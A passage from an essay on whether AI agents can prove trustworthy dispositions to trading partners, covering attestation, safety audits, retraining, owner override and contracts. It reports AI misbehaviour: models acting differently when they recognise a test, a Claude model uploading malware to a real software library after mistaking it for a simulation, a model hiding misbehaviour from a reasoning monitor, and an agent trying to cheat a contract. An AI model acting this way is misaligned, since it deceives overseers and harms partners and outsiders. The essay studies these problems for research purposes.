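Erlei then let human experts hand their decisions to a language model and choose its objective. Many told it to benefit the market as a whole instead of maximising their own profit. When customers could see the objective, they favoured these experts, who outcompeted both those who gave their models selfish objectives and those who decided for themselves. The gain disappeared when customers couldn't see the objective. The visible instruction worked like a visible conscience, but only because the experiment disclosed it truthfully. Erlei notes that outside the laboratory, a seller's statement about an agent's objective may be cheap talk unless regulators enforce it.

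## Whether advanced agents could prove or fake a disposition

Suppose the trustee is an AI agent that promises to return 4 of the 6 euros. Before relying on the promise, the trustor needs to know which system he is dealing with, how it will act in a situation nobody has tested, that nobody will alter it before it has to pay, and that its owner can't order it to keep the money. Suppose also that he would lose his money if he were wrong about any one of these. If he is 90% sure of each, and the four are independent, he is only 66% sure of all four. He needs to be more than 75% sure to hand over his 3 euros, so he would have to be over 93% sure of each.

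### Which system is running

An agent's name or account doesn't prove its disposition. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present a valid identity credential while running a compromised model. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) likewise separates a credential, which establishes who is acting and for whom, from any claim about the agent's reliability. The agent's instructions matter too, so *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) requires that partners can check the model and prompt actually running.

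Remote attestation can provide such a check. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area of a computer that protects a program from tampering even if the rest of the machine is compromised. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the technique works.

1. The program loads into the sealed area, and the hardware computes its fingerprint, a short code that would come out differently if anybody changed the program.
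2. The program takes an input and produces an answer. The hardware signs a statement containing the program's fingerprint and another fingerprint of the input and answer.
3. The partner checks the signature against a key that the platform's operator or manufacturer has published. He then works out the fingerprint of the program he expected and compares the two.

Jin and colleagues used this to prove that an agent's answers had passed through a guardrail, a filter that checks them for harmful or false content. They simulated cheating by changing the filter's code, the signed statement or the answer, and the check caught all 210 attempts. But the agent entered the sealed area as a secret that the hardware did not fingerprint. A partner therefore learns that a filter ran but nothing about the agent. The content filter caught only 54% of unsafe text, and Jin and colleagues warn against advertising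 their method as proof of safety.

Attesting the model itself is harder. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined what Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offer and found that none lets customers verify in this way which model produced an answer. Anthropic and Google sign records of a model's reasoning, but only so that their own systems can check them later. Ansari thinks the hardware is ready and that companies could offer attested models within two or three years. However, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) argues that memory limits and lost speed make it impractical to run large models entirely inside sealed hardware. Purely mathematical proofs can show that a particular model gave an answer while keeping the model secret, but they are still far too slow for the largest models.

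If agents could exchange attested fingerprints, they could at least recognise exact copies of themselves, as CliqueBot does. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes a system in which agents' messages carry a fingerprint of their whole software configuration. An agent that meets a copy of itself with the same instructions can ask what it would do in the other's place. The fingerprint of any other system is useful only if someone already knows how that system behaves.

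### How it will act in cases nobody has tested

An auditor could supply that information. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) proposes running safety tests inside sealed hardware and publishing the signed results in a public registry, so that users can verify that they are dealing with the model that passed. Suppose an agent keeps its promise in all of 300 tests. An agent that broke one promise in a hundred would pass them all only about 5% of the time, so the auditor can be fairly confident that this agent's true rate of broken promises is lower. This assumes that real deals resemble the tests and that the agent behaves the same way in both.

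An agent's behaviour in tests may not show how it behaves elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance from the internal activity of each of six models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test.

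Kaplan's own experiment shows that a model's answers can also fail to reveal a change even when the model isn't strategically hiding it. He trained two small models further on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. He then read their internal activity and asked questions that measured, for example, whether they would seek extra resources for themselves or accept being stopped. In Llama 3.1 8B, the answers and the internal readings changed together as the harmful share rose. In Qwen3.5-9B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, the internal readings also changed, but the answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice even when three quarters of the training was harmful, and differed only at 90%.

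When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same model's answers shifted steadily with the harmful share. The written reasoning was about as well-behaved as the answers, so the model was not using it to plan harm in secret. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text also seemed to hide part of the shift. A partner could still be badly misled, because an owner who turned reasoning off to save money would deploy an agent with a different disposition from the one the auditor tested.

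Internal readings would have warned him, but most partners can't take such readings because they can use a model only through its owner's service. Kaplan's readings also tracked traits that researchers had already learned to locate. A trustor would need an equally dependable reading of promise-keeping from much larger models.

Developers can also publish how they intend a model to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and conduct the company trains Claude towards. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good judgement to setting strict rules, because rules can fail in situations nobody foresaw, and it accepts that this makes Claude less predictable. It favours firm rules in some cases, including when the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate the model. This reason is close to Schelling's argument for binding oneself.

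A trustor who reads Claude's constitution learns what Anthropic is aiming for, but the company warns that Claude's behaviour may not match it and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. According to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), Neerav Kingsland of Anthropic's in-house think tank told a Harvard audience that he would not say Claude follows the constitution 100% of the time. In one incident, the Claude model Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was working on a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real public software library, arguably breaking one of the constitution's absolute prohibitions.

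The same mistake could lead an agent to break a sincere promise. An agent that would never knowingly cheat a real trustor might keep all 6 euros if it mistook the deal for a test. Testing it more often could make this worse by giving it more reason to suspect that any given deal is a test.

### Whether it will stay the same, and who can overrule it

The trustor pays first, so an attestation on Monday won't protect him if the owner retrains the agent on Tuesday. He can ask for a new attestation on Wednesday and discover the change, but by then he has handed over his money.

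Such changes can happen without malice. Kaplan notes that companies update models without changing their names, and that further training on harmless material can weaken a model's safety training. He also cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

For an AI agent, retraining is close to a real version of the imaginary pill that abolishes guilt. It can remove the disposition, and the owner can do it even if the agent would have refused the pill.

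Some checks on retraining are possible. *Trusting What You Cannot See* applies random spot checks to fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. If a company faked a tenth of the steps and an auditor examined 30 at random, the auditor would miss the fraud only about 4% of the time. These checks can establish how a company trained a model in the past, but they can't stop the company from retraining it later.

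The published values can also change, and Anthropic expects to revise its constitution in important ways. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* asks the company to promise to at least consult the document's primary author, Amanda Askell, and the latest Claude Opus model about any change, and to announce publicly if it overrides either of them. Partners would then hear about some changes, but the company could still make them.

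Even if nobody retrains an agent, its owner may still be able to stop it or give it new orders once the money arrives. Anthropic deliberately keeps this power over Claude. For now, it asks Claude to put not undermining human oversight above its other values, because training may have left flaws that nobody has noticed. A promise from Claude is therefore conditional on Anthropic not halting it before it performs.

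There are good reasons for the exception that lets people stop an agent, since a world of powerful agents that nobody could stop would be much more dangerous than one with a few broken promises. The exception threatens a partner mainly when the owner profits from using it. If stopping the agent automatically returned the trustor's 3 euros, the owner could still intervene at any time but would gain nothing by doing it to cheat the trustor.

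Without such an arrangement, the trustor has to trust the owner as well as the agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how firms lose control over risks as their agents start dealing with other organisations' agents. It does not cover failures in which a human owner breaks the agreed rules, which this trustor has most reason to fear.

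### Copies, records and free apologies

A human trustee has one body and one conscience, and she can't easily get rid of either. An agent's owner, however, can make unlimited copies of it, and *AI Identity* (2026) notes that the copies are cryptographically indistinguishable.

Copying an agent helps partners gather evidence about it, because a thousand copies can build up a longer record in a day than a person could in a lifetime. But a record from one version may not apply to the next, or to the same version under different instructions. And ten thousand kept promises worth 6 euros each don't show whether a calculating agent would keep one worth 600,000.

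Somebody who obtains a copy of an agent can also rehearse against it. Before an ultimatum game, a proposer could try every offer on the copy and find the lowest one it accepts. This would help a truly stubborn responder, since the proposer would learn that she rejects low offers, but it would hurt one who makes predictable exceptions, because the proposer would find them.

An agent that can modify itself could adopt a binding rule just before a deal, but it could also delete the rule afterwards. To make its commitment believable, it would have to give up the ability to modify itself and prove that it had done so. Self-modification lets agents commit faster, which worsens the race to commit first, but it doesn't make their commitments more believable.

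Signs of feeling lose most of their value as evidence of a disposition, because an AI agent can't give itself away by blushing. A language model can easily write that it would feel terrible about letting somebody down, whether or not anything in it would stop it from doing so. Asking it directly is no better because, as Kaplan points out, a model's description of itself comes from the same parameters whose change the questioner wants to detect.

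### Enforcing the promise from outside

People have long relied on contracts, and on courts to enforce them, to do business without knowing one another's intentions. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, argue that this won't be enough for AI agents. The law doesn't generally treat an agent as a person who can be held liable for a breach, and even if it did, the agent might not care. They therefore want to make breach impossible, whatever the agent's character.

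In their example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The procedure works as follows.

1. The two sides write a contract precise enough for a computer to check. Spending must never exceed 2,000 euros, only the consulate may receive the passport, and every hotel must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. An AI model and prompt that both sides have chosen in advance supply the ratings.
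2. A program called the Airlock takes custody of the passport and a 300-euro fee. Both sides use remote attestation to check that it is running the published software.
3. The agency's agent works inside the Airlock and can affect the outside world only by asking it to carry out actions, such as booking a room.
4. For each request, the Airlock writes out a mathematical statement that the action can't break the contract. The agent must supply a proof of that statement.
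5. A small program checks the proof. If it is valid, the Airlock carries out the action. If not, nothing happens and the agent learns why.
6. When the agent proves that it has finished the job, the Airlock pays the fee without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days run out, the family gets a refund.

The statement in step 4 relies on a description of what each action can do. Let D(*i*, *s*, *s′*) mean that action *i*, begun in situation *s*, could lead to situation *s′*, and let C(*s′*) mean that *s′* respects the contract. The agent must prove that

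D(*i*, *s*, *s′*) implies C(*s′*), for every *s′*.

If the agent has already committed 900 euros, a booking that can cost at most 1,100 passes because the total can't exceed 2,000, but one that could cost 1,101 fails. The agent may not know everything about *s*, so its proof must cover every situation consistent with what it can see, including changes that might occur while the Airlock checks the proof. The Airlock also rejects actions that the description doesn't cover, since these would satisfy the condition trivially.

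Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that tries to cheat.

| The agent's request | What happens |
|---|---|
| Book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission | Refused, because the hotel has no rating |
| Rate the Belvedere, then ask for a better rating | The rating is 5 both times |
| Rate the Hotel Aurora, then book it for 900 euros | The rating is 8, and the booking goes through |
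| Send the passport to an address in a fraudulent email | Refused, because the address is not the consulate's |
| Collect the fee before the consulate grants the visa | Refused |
| Collect the fee after the consulate grants it | The agency receives 300 euros |

FairBot requires a proof about how another program will behave, which nobody can supply for a large language model, whereas the Airlock requires a proof only about the next action. The family therefore doesn't have to know which model the agency uses, whether somebody has retrained it, or what its owner has told it to do. They still need to know that the Airlock's published software is running, which attestation can confirm.

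Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds at every moment even if the agent is malicious, and a computer has checked the formal version of their results. The proof assumes that the checker accepts only valid proofs, that the Airlock runs as published, and that the descriptions include everything an action can do. Protecting the family's money also requires the Airlock's records to stay accurate. If a hotel adds a charge that its booking service doesn't report, the records will show a trip within budget when the family has overspent.

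The system's practical value is still untested. Even an honest agent can't do its job if it can't find a proof in time, and nobody knows how often this would happen. So far, the framework covers only one agent under one contract.

### What a contract leaves out

A contract can also be formally correct but fail to capture what its parties meant. Ciliberto and colleagues imagine one that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. The agent could satisfy every clause and leave the family with a useless trip. Some terms, such as whether a hotel suits a family, need an expert's judgement, and a hotel could write its description to sway the expert. A contract also can't respond to a failure that its records don't show.

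Contracts also don't protect outsiders. A device that makes promises unbreakable can do the same for threats, or for an agreement between two companies to overcharge everyone else. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest requiring approval or disclosure for some contracts, but leave open who should decide which ones to allow.

When a deal's terms don't cover a situation, a partner would like the agent to understand what the deal was for. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) offer a way to think about this in *Full-Stack Alignment*, though their subject is how AI systems and institutions can serve what people value. They object to representing values as a ranking of preferences because a ranking omits the reasons. In a ranking, someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure.

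Edelman and colleagues also think written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution, lack the structure needed to reason from them reliably. They propose thick models of value, which record how values and norms fit together and what justifies them. A model could record, for example, that somebody values honesty because it makes trust possible. An agent could then work out what honesty requires in a new situation, and people could trace its decision back to something they had already endorsed.

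The family's agent could use such a model to tell the agency's agent that the parents want a week's rest together. An agent that shared this aim would see that a hotel in the wrong city defeats it, even if the contract had no clause about cities. Values could also keep an agent from harming outsiders, which the parties to a contract may not want to forbid.

This proposal brings back the problem that the Airlock avoids. An agent can easily claim to share the family's values, so the family would again need to know how it will act, whether it will stay the same and who can overrule it. Edelman and colleagues themselves say that thick models are still mostly theoretical and that few exist. Shared values also don't settle how to divide money, because two agents that both care about fairness can still fight over how to define it.

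Shared values can be more useful when a contract limits what the partner stands to lose. Suppose an honest trustee gives the trustor 2 euros in cash and 2 euros' worth of careful work. A contract can guarantee the cash but not the care, which nobody can specify. If *q* is the chance that the trustee is honest, trusting her under the contract brings him 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*) euros on average. This exceeds the 3 euros he has if he doesn't trust her when *q* is above 50%. Without the contract, *q* would have to be above 75%.

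### Three views of the advantage

Some research suggests that binding dispositions will become more profitable because partners will be able to inspect minds. The main evidence is that they can examine an AI system in ways they cannot examine a person. They can run thousands of tests on a copy, and Kaplan's internal readings revealed a change that the model's answers concealed. Checking also becomes cheap when many partners share the cost. Spending 100,000 euros to vet a human trustee is not worthwhile for a 3-euro deal, but the same spending on an agent whose copies make a million deals comes to 10 cents per deal.

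Barasz and colleagues provide the theoretical basis for this view by showing that agents that can read each other's code can cooperate even in a single encounter. The audits that Schnabl and colleagues propose are a step towards putting it into practice. Neither group claims that anyone will soon be able to read a language model's character, so the full view goes further than their work. It assumes that internal readings will stay reliable in much larger models, even when developers want to defeat the readings, that owners will let independent auditors look inside, and that the system an auditor approves is the one other parties deal with.

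On the opposite view, the advantage will vanish because fakes will become cheap. This extends an objection Samuelson made about human preferences. An owner who spends 100,000 euros training an agent to pass as honest and uses its copies in a million trust games pays 10 cents per deception. An honest trustee who always gets the money earns 2 euros, and a trustee who gets it and cheats earns 6. The mimic therefore does better than the honest trustee if it passes more than 35% of the time, since 6 × 0.35 − 0.10 = 2. A person who had to spend 4 euros' worth of effort on each deception would do no better than the honest trustee even if she always succeeded. In terms of Heller and Mohlin's test, copying makes the cost of deception tiny while the gain from cheating stays the same.

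Better detectors may not fix this, because developers can train against them. Kaplan cites work by Baker and colleagues, who penalised a model whenever a monitor caught misbehaviour in its written reasoning. The model learned to keep misbehaving while writing reasoning that looked innocent.

This view holds only if partners judge agents one at a time, because copying also makes fakes easier to expose. Suppose each act of cheating has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming public. A person who cheats ten times has a 99% chance of never being exposed, but if a thousand copies each cheat once, the chance that none is exposed is only 37%. Once one copy is exposed, everybody can refuse to deal with any agent that has the same fingerprint. An owner could get a new fingerprint by retraining the agent slightly, so partners would also have to be suspicious of unfamiliar fingerprints, which would put honest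 newcomers at a disadvantage. Checking fingerprints also depends on attestation that the large providers don't yet offer.

Ciliberto and colleagues are the clearest supporters of the third view, that the advantage will pass to agents with outside enforcement. They want people to be able to hire agents they cannot inspect, with guarantees that don't depend on the agent's intentions. The finding that some models cooperated far more once they could sign contracts fits this view. The view depends on the parties being able to write down what matters to them and observe whether it happened, on somebody maintaining trustworthy Airlocks, and on ordinary people being able to afford them.

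If a contract covers everything, a trustee with a conscience and one without both return 4 euros and keep 2, so selection neither favours the conscience nor works against it. But most deals would leave something out, and a partial contract could then help honest agents survive. If the contract guarantees the 2 euros of cash, a cheat gains 4 euros from each deal by skimping on the work, and an honest trustee gains 2. Honest trustees then earn more than cheats if they are trusted more than twice as often, rather than the more than three times as often needed without a contract. People judging strangers in the experiments didn't manage even twice as often, so the trustor would still need some way to tell the two apart.
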